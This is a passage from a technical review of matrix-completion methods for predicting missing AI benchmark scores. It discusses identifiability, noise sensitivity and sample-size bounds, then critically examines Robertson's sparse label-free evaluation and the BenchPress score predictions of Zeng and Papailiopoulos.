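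The information must also be spread over the rows and columns. Candès and Recht give the example of a matrix with a 1 in one corner and zeros elsewhere. It has rank 1, but an analyst who sees a random 90% of its cells still has a one in ten chance of seeing only zeros. A very hard benchmark on which one model has solved one item looks just like this. They measure the spread by coherence. For the models in a rank-1 matrix, it is

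μ = m × (largest u_i²) / (sum of all u_i²)

This is 1 when all the models have factors of equal size and m when only one model has a non-zero factor. If 29 models have a factor of 1 and the thirtieth has a factor of 5, μ is about 14. The higher the coherence, the more cells the guarantee requires.

Finally, enough cells must be observed. For a matrix of rank r whose larger dimension is n, Candès and Recht's result requires a multiple of n^1.2 r log n observed cells. Candès and Tao reduced this to nr times a power of log n, under a stricter condition on the spread. They also showed that when cells are sampled at random, no method can succeed with fewer than on the order of nr log n.

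The logarithm arises because cells chosen at random must reach every row and column. If an evaluator picked 229 random cells from the 30 by 200 matrix, the number of free parameters at rank 1, about 62 of the 200 columns would have no measured cell. At 600 cells, about 8 columns would still be empty, and covering every column would usually take about 1,200 cells, or 20% of the matrix. An evaluator who chooses the cells deliberately can reach every row and column without these extra cells.

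These results describe how the requirement grows with the size of the matrix. They don't say what coverage a benchmark matrix needs. Recht (2009), in *A Simpler Approach to Matrix Completion*, gives a bound with an explicit constant:

number of cells ≥ 32 μ β r (m + n) (ln 2n)²

where μ is now a combined measure of coherence, at least 1, and β is a number above 1 that sets the probability of success. For the 30 by 200 matrix at rank 1, even the most favorable values require more than 264,000 cells, and the matrix has 6,000. The largest benchmark that Qu and colleagues fitted had 2,211 models and 12,032 items, or about 27 million cells, and the bound comes to 46 million. Completion may still work on matrices like these, but the evidence has to come from hiding measured scores and predicting them.

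### Groups of models with nothing in common

Like item response models, matrix completion can compare two groups of models only if overlapping results link them. These two groups have run on different benchmarks:

| Model | Benchmark 1 | Benchmark 2 | Benchmark 3 | Benchmark 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.6 | | |
| B | 0.6 | 0.4 | | |
| C | | | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| D | | | 0.5 | 0.3 |

An additive model fits all eight scores perfectly if the abilities are 0.8, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.5 and the difficulties are 0, 0.2, 0 and 0.2, which ranks A above C. But the fit is equally good if the abilities of C and D and the difficulties of benchmarks 3 and 4 are all raised by 0.2, and then C ranks above A. The scores alone don't determine which ranking is right, and running more models within each group wouldn't help.

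Software will still produce a ranking. If the analyst rescales each column to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, as Zeng and Papailiopoulos do, A and C tie exactly, because rescaling this way amounts to assuming that the two groups are equally strong on average.

One can check for this problem by drawing a dot for each row and each column, and joining a row's dot to a column's dot when the cell where they meet has a measured score. At rank 1, one can recover the whole matrix only if the drawing is connected, meaning that a path links every pair of dots. Király and Tomioka (2012) give two examples in *A Combinatorial Algebraic Approach for the Identifiability of Low-Rank Matrix Completion*. Both have five measured cells in a 3 by 3 matrix, which has five free parameters at rank 1. The top row, the center and the bottom-left corner are enough to recover the matrix, but the four corners and the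 center aren't, because the center shares no row or column with the corners. The paper also shows that recovery at rank r requires the drawing to stay connected after removing any r − 1 measured cells, though this isn't always enough.

Running A on benchmark 3 would connect the two groups above, but every comparison between them would then depend on that one score. A 5-point error in it would shift all of those comparisons by 5 points. Longer paths also accumulate error. To predict C's score on benchmark 1, the additive model takes C's score on benchmark 3, subtracts A's score on benchmark 3 and adds A's score on benchmark 1. That prediction uses three measured scores, and predicting B's score on benchmark 4 uses five. *Obtaining Error-Minimizing Estimates and Universal Entry-Wise Error Bounds* (Király and Theran, 2013) shows that for rank-1 matrices, on a logarithmic scale, the error variance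 of such a prediction is the sum of the variances of the cells along the path. Combining several paths reduces this variance. An analyst who knows how noisy the scores are can therefore calculate an error bound for each empty cell before estimating any of them, and see where an extra run would help most.

### Dividing by a small score

In the 2 by 2 block, the additive model predicts B's missing score by adding and subtracting, and the rank-1 model by multiplying and dividing:

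additive: 0.3 + 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.6

rank 1: 0.3 × 0.4 / 0.1 = 1.2

Both have three free parameters and fit the three known scores perfectly, but one gives a plausible value for the missing score and the other gives an impossible one.

Now suppose that noise turns A's 0.1 into 0.05. This is an ordinary error, since a model with a true accuracy of 10% has a standard error of 5 points on a 36-item benchmark. The additive prediction rises to 0.65 and the rank-1 prediction to 2.4. The table adds two other methods:

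| Method | Prediction if A's score is 0.10 | Prediction if A's score is 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Rank-1 product | 1.20 | 2.40 |
| Additive on the logit scale | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| Nuclear-norm minimization | 0.10 | 0.05 |

The rank-1 prediction divides by A's score, so halving that score doubles the prediction. When A's score is near 0.1, a one-point error in it moves the prediction by about 12 points. If the three known scores were 0.6, 0.7 and 0.65, the same error would move the prediction by only about 1.3 points. Király and Theran use the same 2 by 2 case to show that the error in the prediction grows without limit as the denominator approaches zero. If the noise makes values near zero likely enough, no estimator of the missing cell has bounded variance.

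Limiting predictions to the range from 0 to 1 hides the errors but doesn't correct them. The predictions of 1.2 and 2.4 would both become 1, so the model would appear to have a perfect score.

At higher ranks the division becomes a matrix inversion. Suppose that r historical models have complete rows and the new model has run r of the items. If the matrix has rank r exactly, Candès and Recht note, the rest of the new model's row is

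M₂₁ M₁₁⁻¹ M₁₂

where M₂₁ holds the new model's measured scores, M₁₁ holds the historical models' scores on the same r items, and M₁₂ holds their scores on the others. They call this scheme "rather fragile to noise". It is most fragile when M₁₁ is nearly singular, for example because two of the historical models have almost the same scores on the chosen items. The formula then tells them apart by a tiny difference, which may be pure noise, and scales it up. More historical models, more measured items and some regularization all make this less likely.

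### Rank, regularization and score scale

Each extra factor can capture a real difference between models, but it can also fit noise. If an evaluator has measured 600 cells of the 30 by 200 matrix, a rank-2 fit has 456 free parameters. A rank-3 fit has 681, more than the number of measured scores, so it may reproduce all of them and still predict the others badly. Even when the matrix has more measured cells than the fit has parameters, a model with only three measured cells provides no check on a three-factor fit. Analysts therefore choose the rank by hiding some measured scores and testing how well each rank predicts them. In the public matrix of Zeng and Papailiopoulos, the error was lowest at rank 2.

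Weak regularization has much the same effect as a high rank because it lets the factors take extreme values, while strong regularization makes models look more alike than they are. *Can We Predict Performance of Large Models across Vision-Language Tasks?* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) applied probabilistic matrix factorization, which replaces λ with bell-curve priors on the factors, to 108 models and 176 datasets. For models and datasets with few scores, the method tended to predict roughly the average. With fewer than 10% of the cells measured, it did worse than predicting the average score every time. Adding facts about the models, such as their size and the component that processes images, improved the predictions.

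The choice of scale also matters, because a matrix can have low rank on one scale but not on another. The first three methods in the table all use the same calculation, B's known score plus A's second score minus A's first. The additive model applies it to the raw scores, the rank-1 product to their logarithms, and the third method to their logits, as the Rasch model does. If an item response model holds, the logits have low rank but the probabilities generally don't, so fitting raw percentages may take extra factors just to describe how scores flatten out near 0% and 100%.

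The logit scale keeps predictions between 0 and 1, but it magnifies errors at the extremes. The difference between 1% and 2% is 0.70 on the logit scale, compared with 0.04 between 50% and 51%. That is why the logit prediction in the table moves by 12 points and the additive one by 5. A score of exactly 0% or 100% has an infinite logit, so Zeng and Papailiopoulos move such scores slightly inwards before converting them. This adjustment makes no sense for single right-or-wrong answers, because every one of them is 0% or 100%. Modelling those answers requires a likelihood, as in item response models.

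Columns in different units cause a simpler problem. Ratings from head-to-head chatbot comparisons can run into the thousands, so without rescaling, their errors would far outweigh those of benchmarks scored from 0 to 100. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that skipping the rescaling made most methods less accurate.

### Rows with fewer measured cells than factors

Suppose two factors determine the scores, and a new model has been tested on only one benchmark, where it scored 0.6. A model strong in the first factor and weak in the second could have got that score, and so could one with the opposite profile. Better estimates of the benchmarks' factors wouldn't show which profile the new model has. Regularization determines which of the possible profiles the method uses, usually one close to the average.

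Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Matrix Completion from Ultra-Sparse Samples*, study matrices in which every row is this sparse. With fewer measured cells per row than the matrix rank, accurate completion is impossible. When rows far outnumber columns, though, it is still possible to learn how the columns relate to one another. Their target is the matrix

T = MᵀM / n

where M is the full matrix and n is now its number of rows. Each cell of T is the average product of the scores in two columns. To estimate it, they average over the rows that have both scores. Many pairs of columns never occur together. With 10,000 rows, 1,000 columns and about two measured cells per row, only about 4% of pairs do. The method fills in the other pairs by fitting a low-rank matrix to the ones it has.

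For d columns, C measured cells per row and a permitted error of ε², the number of rows must be at least a constant times

d r⁵ log d / (C² ε²)

Going from one factor to two therefore multiplies the requirement by 32. The proof also assumes that every row is a copy of one of r typical rows. For AI models, this would mean only r kinds of model, with identical scores within each kind. Zhang and colleagues do not resolve the more realistic case in which each row is a mixture of the factors. Their algorithm also requires the rank as an input, though an analyst can choose it by testing predictions on hidden data.

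Most benchmark matrices have fewer models than items, so this result applies only if the items are the rows and the models are the columns. With 10,000 items and 30 models, the method would estimate how similarly each pair of models performs across the items, even if only a few models had run each item. It could not predict which items a particular model would fail.

Once the column structure is known, least squares can recover the rest of a row from about r log d measured cells, where r is the number of factors and d is the number of columns. For two factors and 200 columns, r log d is about 11, which must still be multiplied by an unspecified constant. An evaluator with complete historical results already has the column structure, so the number of cells measured in the new model's row limits the prediction.

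## How much coverage is enough: measurements at one third of the matrix

Evaluators have to find out how much coverage a benchmark matrix needs by hiding some of the scores and predicting them, because the classical guarantees for matrix completion don't provide an answer. Robertson (2025), in *Identity-Link IRT for Label-Free LLM Evaluation*, did this with three matrices of about 30 rows each. With a third of the cells, an additive model predicted hidden scores almost as well as it did with 80%, and it ranked the rows in nearly the same order.

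### How the scores arise

The three tasks, none of which has an answer key, are summarizing medical papers (PubMed), translating book passages (OPUS) and reviewing papers submitted to the machine-learning conference ICLR. Each row of the matrix is an agent, which is a language model given particular instructions. Some instructions asked for faithful work, and others for an unusual style, deliberate distortion or minimal effort.

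A judge model, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, compares two responses at a time. Robertson writes that it decides whether they come from the same agent. But the responses and the judge's decisions come from an earlier study, which put a different question to the judge. Robertson and Koyejo (2025), in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, asked whether two responses came from the same task or source text. That version fits the formula in both papers, which contrasts real pairs (responses to one source) with shuffled pairs (responses to different sources):

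pair score = share of real pairs judged "same" − share of shuffled pairs judged "same"

If the judge answers "same" for 90% of the real pairs and 20% of the shuffled ones, the pair score is 0.7. If the judge guesses, the score is about 0. The score is a lower bound on total variation distance mutual information (TVD-MI), which measures how much two agents' responses have in common because they are about the same source. A vague or invented summary tends to score low because it shares few details with other summaries of the same paper. Robertson and Koyejo note that the score measures shared information, not correctness.

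The cell for agent i and item j is the average of agent i's pair scores with the other agents on that item. With 30 agents, each cell averages 29 comparisons. Scores can run from −1 to 1. They have a mean of 0.18 and a standard deviation of 0.31, and 2% to 3% of them are exactly −1 or 1.

The two papers also describe the agents differently. Robertson lists GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B as the faithful agents. Robertson and Koyejo report generating the responses with GPT-4o-mini alone, under about 30 sets of instructions, and adding some human-written references. If their account is right, most rows come from one model instructed to do good or bad work. Such rows probably differ from each other more than rival models near the top of a leaderboard do, which makes them easier to rank.

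### The additive fit and the rectangle test

Robertson fits the additive model, ability minus difficulty, to the raw scores:

s_ij ≈ θ_i − b_j

Statisticians call this an identity link, in contrast to the Rasch model's logit link. The fit minimizes

Σ (s_ij − θ_i + b_j)² + λ (Σ θ_i² + Σ b_j²), with the first sum over measured cells only

The difficulties must add up to zero, and λ is one millionth, too small to have much effect. The algorithm alternates between estimating abilities and difficulties. An agent's ability is the average of s_ij + b_j over its measured cells, which raises the estimate for an agent measured on harder items. An item's difficulty is the average of θ_i − s_ij over the agents measured on it. The model limits predictions to the range from −1 to 1.

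If scores are additive, one agent's lead over another is the same on every item. The rectangle test checks this with two agents, i and i′, and two items, j and j′:

Δ = s_ij − s_i′j − s_ij′ + s_i′j′

Suppose agent A scores 0.5 and 0.2 on two items and agent B scores 0.3 and 0.1. A leads by 0.2 on the first item and 0.1 on the second, so Δ is 0.1. In a perfectly additive matrix, Δ is zero for every rectangle.

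Robertson sampled 20,000 rectangles from each matrix. The median size of Δ was 0.129 for PubMed, 0.150 for OPUS and 0.080 for ICLR, and Δ exceeded 0.5 in size in about one rectangle in twenty. He recommends running the test on a small complete block before using sparse evaluation, and treats a median below 0.2 as good enough.

The test can't show whether deviations from the additive model are all noise or partly due to agents' particular strengths. If they are all independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ in every cell, the median size of Δ is about 1.35σ. The PubMed median then implies a σ of about 0.10, close to the model's error on hidden cells. Repeated runs of the same cells would separate the noise from the agents' strengths.

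Converting the scores to logits raised the medians to between 0.44 and 0.59, but much of the increase comes from the change of units. Turning a score s into a probability, (1 + s)/2, and then into a logit stretches small differences by a factor of at least 2 everywhere on the scale. Robertson concludes from the increase that the logistic scale distorts an additive structure, but errors on hidden cells are a fairer comparison, and they are nearly equal, at 0.121 for the additive model and 0.123 for the logistic one. The raw scale has a practical advantage because scores of −1 or 1 need no adjustment.

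The paper also derives the additive model from an entropy principle. Among additive matrices that match the measured scores, it picks the one with the smallest sum of squares. This is equivalent to maximizing the total Gini impurity, where each entry s contributes 2p(1 − p) with p = (1 + s)/2. The same argument with Shannon entropy gives the logistic model. Since the derivation assumes an additive matrix, it explains the choice of scale but isn't evidence that real scores are additive.

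### Four ways to choose the cells

Robertson set aside a random 20% of the cells for testing and drew the training cells from the other 80% in four patterns:

- Row sampling gives each agent a random 15%, 30% or 45% of the items.
- Column sampling gives each item a random 15%, 30% or 45% of the agents.
- Hybrid sampling includes each cell independently, with a probability equal to a row fraction times a column fraction.
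- The "n log n" pattern draws C(K + J) ln(K + J) cells at random, where K is the number of agents, J is the number of items and C is a constant. The formula comes from matrix completion theory.

Every pattern includes extra random cells where needed to give each row and column at least three measured cells. The measured cells must also link all the agents and items, for the reasons given in the previous section.

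The three-cell rule is hard to meet below 15% coverage because every column, or item, needs three measured cells. For 200 items that makes 600 cells, or 10% of the PubMed matrix, and random draws need more. At 15% coverage an item has 4.5 measured cells on average, but about 30 of the 200 items would have fewer than three. At 33% there would usually be none.

The paper gives two constants for its 33% result, C = 1.6 in the text and C = 2 in a table caption. They agree if the 20% test set was removed after the cells were drawn. For 30 agents and 200 items, (K + J) ln(K + J) is about 1,251. Multiplying by 1.6 gives 2,001 cells, or 33% of the matrix. Multiplying by 2 gives 2,502, and removing a fifth of those leaves 2,001. The paper also recommends a C between 1.5 and 3 and estimates that this takes 30% to 40% of a full evaluation, but C = 3 would take 63% of this matrix, or 50% after removing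 the test cells.

Row and column sampling both reached an error below 0.12 with about 26% coverage. Hybrid sampling did worse at similar coverage, which Robertson attributes to having no guaranteed number of cells per row or column. That comparison only covers sparse matrices, because the largest hybrid setting, 45% times 45%, measures 20% of the cells. Hybrid and n log n sampling both choose cells at random and differ mainly in how many they choose, so the success of n log n sampling at 33% coverage suggests that the number of cells matters more than their arrangement.

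In all four patterns, the choice of cells doesn't depend on the scores. Public score matrices have the structured gaps that Zeng and Papailiopoulos describe, and a coverage figure from random gaps doesn't apply to them. In one of Kang's simulations, a weak system took only easy items and a strong one took mostly hard items. Ranking by simple averages gave a Spearman correlation of only 0.81 with the true order, although two thirds of the cells were filled.

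### Results at 33% coverage

The dense fit uses all of the 80% of cells outside the test set. The sparse fit uses 33%.

| Data | Agents × items | Error, dense fit | Error, sparse fit | Spearman's rho, sparse against dense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMed summaries | 30 × 200 | 0.111 | 0.117 | 0.972 |
| OPUS translations | 31 × 186 | 0.123 | 0.126 | 0.983 |
| ICLR reviews | 29 × 100 | 0.129 | 0.135 | 0.950 |

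The errors are root mean squared errors on hidden cells. Predicting the overall average for every cell would give an error of about 0.31, so both fits explain most of the variation. On PubMed, observing 33% of the cells instead of 80% raised the error by 5%.

Kendall's tau between the sparse and dense PubMed rankings was 0.890, so about 24 of the 435 pairs of agents changed order. A Spearman correlation of 0.972 among 30 agents corresponds to a typical move of two places. That is accurate enough to sort the agents into strong, middling and weak, but not to determine which of two neighbors is better. The paper overstates the result when it claims at one point that the ranking was preserved "perfectly".

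Simple arithmetic explains why so little accuracy was lost. If the noise in different cells is independent with variance σ², the variance of the error on a hidden cell is about

σ² (1 + 1/n_i + 1/n_j)

where n_i is the number of measured cells in the agent's row and n_j the number in the item's column. The dense fit has about 160 cells per agent and 24 per item. The sparse fit has about 66 and 10. Starting from the dense error of 0.111, the formula predicts a sparse error of about 0.115, close to the measured 0.117. Most of the error is noise in the hidden cell itself, which better estimates of ability and difficulty can't remove.

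The same arithmetic suggests that a larger matrix can need less than one third coverage, because what matters is the number of measured cells per agent and per item. For 100 agents and 1,000 items, the n log n pattern with C = 1.6 would measure 12% of the matrix and still give each item about 12 cells. None of these experiments tested a matrix of that size.

Accuracy eventually falls as coverage decreases. *From TVD Mutual Information to Item Response Theory* (Robertson, 2025), a blog post on the same method, reports that the additive model's error on news summaries from 30 agents was 0.102 for the dense fit, 0.107 at about 28% coverage and 0.128 at about 14%. The error rose sharply below about 8% coverage, where an item has fewer than three measured cells on average.

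### A larger error with a better ranking

Robertson also compared the additive model with other methods on PubMed at 33% coverage:

| Method | Error on hidden cells | Spearman's rho | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive, raw scale | 0.121 | 0.971 | 0.894 |
| Additive, probit scale | 0.122 | 0.965 | 0.876 |
| Additive, logit scale (Rasch) | 0.123 | 0.964 | 0.871 |
| Nuclear norm | 0.126 | 0.974 | 0.894 |
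| Singular value decomposition after filling gaps with averages | 0.172 | 0.923 | 0.807 |
| Unconstrained factorization | 0.196 | 0.983 | 0.913 |

(The probit scale is similar to the logit scale but is based on the bell curve.) Unconstrained factorization had the largest error by far, 62% above the additive model's, but also the highest rank correlations. Its lead in ranking is small: a Kendall's tau of 0.913 instead of 0.894 means about 19 reversed pairs instead of 23, and its Spearman correlation of 0.983 falls within the additive model's confidence interval in the main experiment, 0.942 to 0.986. The table therefore doesn't establish that factorization ranks agents better, but it shows that a method can be much worse at predicting missing scores without being noticeably worse at ranking agents.

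This is possible because an agent's rank depends on a whole row. Split the error in each cell into a part common to the agent's row, with standard deviation τ, and a part specific to the cell, with standard deviation σ. Over J items, the error in the row average has variance

τ² + σ²/J

Cell-specific errors mostly cancel, and with 200 items their contribution shrinks by a factor of 14. The common part doesn't shrink at all.

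Suppose two agents have true averages of 0.30 and 0.25. If one method makes independent cell errors of 0.196, each row average is off by about 0.014, and the method ranks the two agents wrongly about 0.5% of the time. Suppose another method gets the differences between items exactly right but shifts each agent's whole row by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.05. Its cell error is a quarter as large, yet it ranks the agents wrongly 24% of the time. Misjudging an item's difficulty shifts all agents together, so it adds to the cell error without changing their order.

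Factorization errors may cancel particularly well. If an agent's factor is too large, its predictions are too high on items with a positive factor and too low on items with a negative one, so the row average changes little when both kinds of item are present. This explanation is likely but unmeasured, because the paper doesn't report how much of each method's error was common to a row. It also doesn't explain how it ranked agents under methods that have no ability parameter, though averaging each agent's predicted row is the natural choice.

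Prediction errors aren't guaranteed to cancel, and a penalty that pulls an agent's predictions towards a common value can shift its whole row. In *Valid Best-Model Identification for LLM Evaluation via Low-Rank Factorization*, Tolochinsky, Tenzer and Romano (2026) warn that bias in low-rank predictions can lead to the wrong model being chosen as best. They correct each model's average using the prediction errors for that model on randomly drawn items. Fisch and colleagues likewise got a lower error from a matrix completion algorithm after correcting its bias.

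Nuclear-norm minimization doesn't require additivity, yet its error was 0.126 and its rank correlations were as good as the additive model's. This contradicts Robertson's conclusion from the table that the additive constraint is essential. The additive model's error was 0.117 in the main experiment and 0.121 here, at the same coverage, so differences of a few thousandths between methods mean little.

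The two methods with large errors have other weaknesses. One fills two thirds of the matrix with averages and fits them as if they were data. The other, a factorization, is too flexible for the number of observed cells. An additive matrix has rank at most 2, so a factorization with two or more factors could have reproduced the additive solution. If this one had at least two (the paper gives neither its rank nor its penalty), its poor predictions probably came from fitting noise, since each item's factors are estimated from about ten cells. A penalty, or the row and column offsets that Zeng and Papailiopoulos subtract before factorizing, would limit the overfitting.

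### What the ranking was checked against

The rank correlations compare the sparse ranking with the one from the dense fit. Both rankings rely on the same responses and the same judge, and the sparse cells are a subset of the dense ones, so the rankings share some random error. This is the right comparison for an evaluator who only wants to know how the full matrix would have ranked these agents, but it doesn't show that either ranking reflects the quality of the work.

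A second measure, ranking AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen faithful agent has a higher average score than a randomly chosen problematic one. On PubMed it was 0.983 for the dense fit and 0.967 for the sparse one. Four faithful and 15 problematic agents make only 60 pairs, so the two fits differ by one pair. The dense fit ordered 59 pairs correctly and the sparse fit ordered 58.

The sparse fit's AUC was 0.938 on translations but only 0.646 on peer reviews, where its ranking still had a Spearman correlation of 0.950 with the dense ranking. The sparse fit had reproduced a ranking that was itself poor at separating good reviews from bad ones. Robertson attributes the low AUC to the peer-review data, not the missing cells. He gives no dense AUC for that task, but the complete results of the earlier study by Robertson and Koyejo support him. In that study, faithful reviews averaged 0.901,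 low-effort reviews 0.894, and reviews that misreported the paper's results 0.893. Reviews by the human reviewers scored 0.818.

The choice of judge mattered too. When Llama 3 70B replaced GPT-4o-mini on 100 PubMed items, the two judges' agent rankings had a correlation of 0.872, and their item difficulties had a correlation of 0.687. Switching judges changed the ranking more than using only a third of the cells did, although the smaller number of items may account for some of the change.

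### A third of the cells and the cost of a third

On an ordinary benchmark, a cell is one model's attempt at one item, so leaving it empty saves that attempt. Here a cell averages an agent's comparisons with all the other agents, and Robertson's sampling patterns hide averages that have already been computed. Filling the cells of 10 out of 30 agents on one item takes every comparison involving at least one of the ten, which is 245 of the 435 possible pairs, or 56%. It also takes a response from each of the 30 agents, so it saves nothing on generating responses.

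The evaluator could compare the ten agents only with one another, which would take 45 comparisons, or about 10% of all pairs. But each score would then average 9 comparisons instead of 29 and would depend on which other agents were in the sample. An agent compared mainly with careless ones would score lower than it should, and all agents on that item would share the error only if they faced the same opponents. The experiments didn't test this scheme. The reduction would matter for a benchmark with many items, because Robertson and Koyejo ran the judge on each pair in both orders, which took 870 comparisons per item.

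*Mutual Evaluation and Supervision without Peers* (Robertson, 2026) later proposed a way to score an agent without using the other agents' rows. The method runs the agent repeatedly on one task and on fresh tasks, and counts the runs until a response matches the original one. The number of runs is random and has no upper limit.

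## Predicting whole benchmark scores from a few others

In Robertson's experiments, every column was an item from the same task and the gaps were random. Tables of public benchmark scores are harder to complete because their columns range from mathematics contests to web search, and their gaps depend on what developers chose to run and publish. Zeng and Papailiopoulos still predict missing scores with a median error of about 4.6 points. They argue that two factors explain most of the differences between models, but other researchers have found as many as eight in similar data.

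### Collecting the scores

They started with a few recent models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, and gathered every score in the developers' announcements, technical reports and model cards. These documents usually include scores for rival models, so each one led to others. They then added scores from public leaderboards.

The final matrix includes only one configuration of each model and one version of each benchmark. Otherwise, a method could predict a hidden score by copying the same model's score at a different setting. The matrix covers 84 models and 133 benchmarks, and 23.3% of its cells have scores, an average of 31 per model and 20 per benchmark. The models range from Llama 3.2 1B, which is small enough to run on a phone, to GPT-5.5.

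### Two kinds of evidence for two factors

To find out how many factors the data support, they hid some scores and predicted them with Soft-Impute at different ranks. The error was lowest at rank 2 on both the raw and logit scales.

Having close relatives of a model in the training data might have made its scores too easy to predict. The 17 newest models were therefore removed from the training data, and each one's remaining scores were predicted from the older models and two thirds of its own scores. Rank 2 was still best on the logit scale. On the raw scale, ranks 1 to 3 did about equally well.

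They also looked for blocks of the matrix with no gaps, subtracted the column averages and computed the singular value decomposition:

| Benchmarks | Models | Variance explained by one factor | Variance explained by two factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 42 | 90.4% | 97.6% |
| 7 | 11 | 78.2% | 91.2% |
| 10 | 7 | 86.5% | 95.0% |
| 13 | 6 | 89.6% | 95.9% |

These percentages are weaker evidence than they seem, because the blocks are so small. With six models, there can be at most five factors after subtracting each benchmark's average, so the top two would explain at least 40% of the variance even if the scores were pure noise. The blocks also include only benchmarks that many developers report, and less popular benchmarks could depend on other factors.

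### What the factors appear to mean

The first factor looks like general capability. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro have the highest values, and small or old models have the lowest. All 133 benchmarks depend on it in the same direction and to a similar degree. Ranking the models by this factor gives much the same order as ranking them by average rescaled score, with a Spearman correlation of 0.893.

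The second factor has long-context and coding benchmarks at one end and web search and competition mathematics at the other. A model's value on this factor doesn't follow its overall strength. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a higher value than GPT-5.5.

This second interpretation is less certain. Zeng and Papailiopoulos computed both factors from the completed matrix, in which more than three quarters of the cells are predictions from two factors. They confirmed that 131 of the 133 benchmarks also correlate positively with the first factor in the measured scores alone, but they report no such check for the second. The five models at the coding end of the second factor all came out by August 2025, and two of the five benchmarks at the opposite end are mathematics contests held in 2026. The factor may therefore partly reflect which models and benchmarks were current at the same time.

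### The recipe

The BenchPress method converts percentage scores to logits, rescales each column, applies the alternating least squares algorithm described earlier, and converts the results back to percentages. It uses two factors, a penalty of λ = 0.1 and ten random starts. Scores that aren't percentages stay on their own scale.

Rescaling the columns makes the overall average and the column averages zero, so the algorithm's general formula reduces to

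x̂_ij = a_i + u_i1 v_j1 + u_i2 v_j2

where a_i is model i's average on the rescaled benchmarks it has run, and the other terms are the two factors. Suppose a model's average is 1, and the factors subtract 0.3 on a benchmark whose logits have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The predicted logit is 0.7, which is a score of 67%.

The BenchPress formula has three numbers per model, an offset and two factors, although the paper describes only two numbers. The paper uses Soft-Impute, which has no separate model offset, to choose the rank. Because BenchPress adds the offset and still keeps two factors, its predictions on the rescaled logits can have a matrix rank of 3.

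This method was chosen from 84 combinations of seven scales and twelve algorithms. Regressions that predict a benchmark's scores from similar benchmarks, or a model's scores from similar models, were about as accurate but gave no prediction for 21% to 28% of the hidden scores. Using each benchmark's average as the prediction gave a median error of about 10 points.

### Three tests of accuracy

| Test | Known scores for the model | Median error, points |
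|---|---|---|
| Random half of each model's scores hidden | about 15 on average | 4.63 |
| Five chosen benchmarks | up to 5 | 3.93 |
| Five chosen benchmarks, cheap ones only | up to 5 | 4.55 |
| Training data limited to models released earlier | 1 | 9.20 |
| | 5 | 4.83 |
| | 10 | 2.57 |

Changing the filter on the matrix also changed the median error. Before sparse rows and columns were dropped, coverage was 7.6% and the median error was 4.92 points. The strictest usable filter raised coverage to 47.6% and lowered the error to 3.83 points. Some of that improvement may come from which models and benchmarks remained after filtering.

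For the second test, a greedy search added one benchmark at a time, always the one that reduced the error most. It chose GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions), Humanity's Last Exam, the Codeforces programming rating, MMLU-Pro and ARC-AGI-1 (visual puzzles). The error was computed on the same scores the search used, so 3.93 measures how well these five fit the existing matrix, not how well they would predict a new model. The cheap set was GPQA Diamond, MMLU-Pro, Aider Polyglot (code editing), MATH-500 and the AIME 2026 mathematics contest. A search through all 53,130 possible sets of five cheap benchmarks found one only slightly better, with an error of 4.47.

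Random sets of five benchmarks did clearly worse, and Zeng and Papailiopoulos conclude that the choice of benchmarks matters far more than their number. But because coverage is 23%, a typical model has scores on only 1.2 of five randomly chosen benchmarks. It probably has scores on more of the chosen five, which include some of the most widely reported benchmarks. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of better benchmarks from the effect of more known scores.

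The last test is closest to real use. It covers 27 models, from DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 to GPT-5.1 in November. For each model, the training data contained only the scores of earlier models (between 23 and 59 of them) and a few randomly chosen scores of the model itself.

In both the second and the third test, the median error counts known scores as predictions with zero error. This matters most for models with few scores. With ten scores known, the seven models with at most 25 scores had median errors between 0.5 and 1.8 points, because 40% or more of their "predictions" were exact. The three models with more than 60 scores had median errors of 4.2 to 5.7. The median number of scores across the 27 models was 34. For a model with that many, the reported median is only about the 31st percentile of the errors on hidden scores when ten scores are known, and about the 43rd when five are known.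 The true median error with five known scores is therefore somewhat above the reported 4.83, and the apparent improvement to 2.57 with ten is largely due to counting the known scores.

The method also worked on other collections. On a matrix built from HELM, with 57% coverage, its median error was 2.87 points, compared with 4.12 for predicting each benchmark's median. On a matrix built from Every Eval Ever, with only 8% coverage, the corresponding errors were 2.89 and 7.00 points. On an enlarged version of the paper's own matrix from August 2026, with 129 models, 253 benchmarks and 15% coverage, the method's median error was 4.43 points. Coverage alone is evidently a poor guide to accuracy across collections.

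### How often the order is right

In the random-half test, BenchPress also correctly ordered 83.8% of pairs of models on the same benchmark where at least one of the two scores was a prediction. Among pairs whose true scores were at least five points apart, it ordered 92.1% correctly.

About 23% of the pairs were closer than five points. The two percentages are medians across benchmarks, so we can only estimate how many of these close pairs were ordered correctly. The estimate is about 56%, barely better than chance, so predicted scores are little help in choosing between close competitors. BenchPress also identified only 72.4% of the models in the true top tenth of a benchmark.

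The benchmarks that best predict the order of models differ from those that best predict their scores. The search for benchmarks that best order pairs at least five points apart again started with GPQA Diamond, which alone ordered 78.9% of the pairs correctly. Adding the next four selections, BrowseComp (web search), Codeforces, DROP and ScreenSpot-Pro (finding things on a computer screen), raised this to 86.3%, and using ten benchmarks raised it to 88.9%.

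### Which predictions to trust

Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested 16 possible influences on prediction error and found clear evidence for eight. A benchmark was easier to predict if models' scores on it varied little, if many models had scores on it, and if another benchmark correlated strongly with it. A model was easier to predict if it had many known scores, if a similar model was in the data, and if the training data included recent models. Reasoning models and high-scoring models were also easier to predict.

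Removing all benchmarks of the same category made no clear difference, and neither did removing all models from the same developer. Removing the developer's models narrowly missed the significance threshold of 0.01 on one measure (p = 0.011), so a small effect is quite possible.

Knowing more models' scores on a benchmark made predictions more accurate, with diminishing returns. On 23 widely reported benchmarks, the median error was 5.8 points with five known scores per benchmark, 5.0 with ten and 4.7 with twenty.

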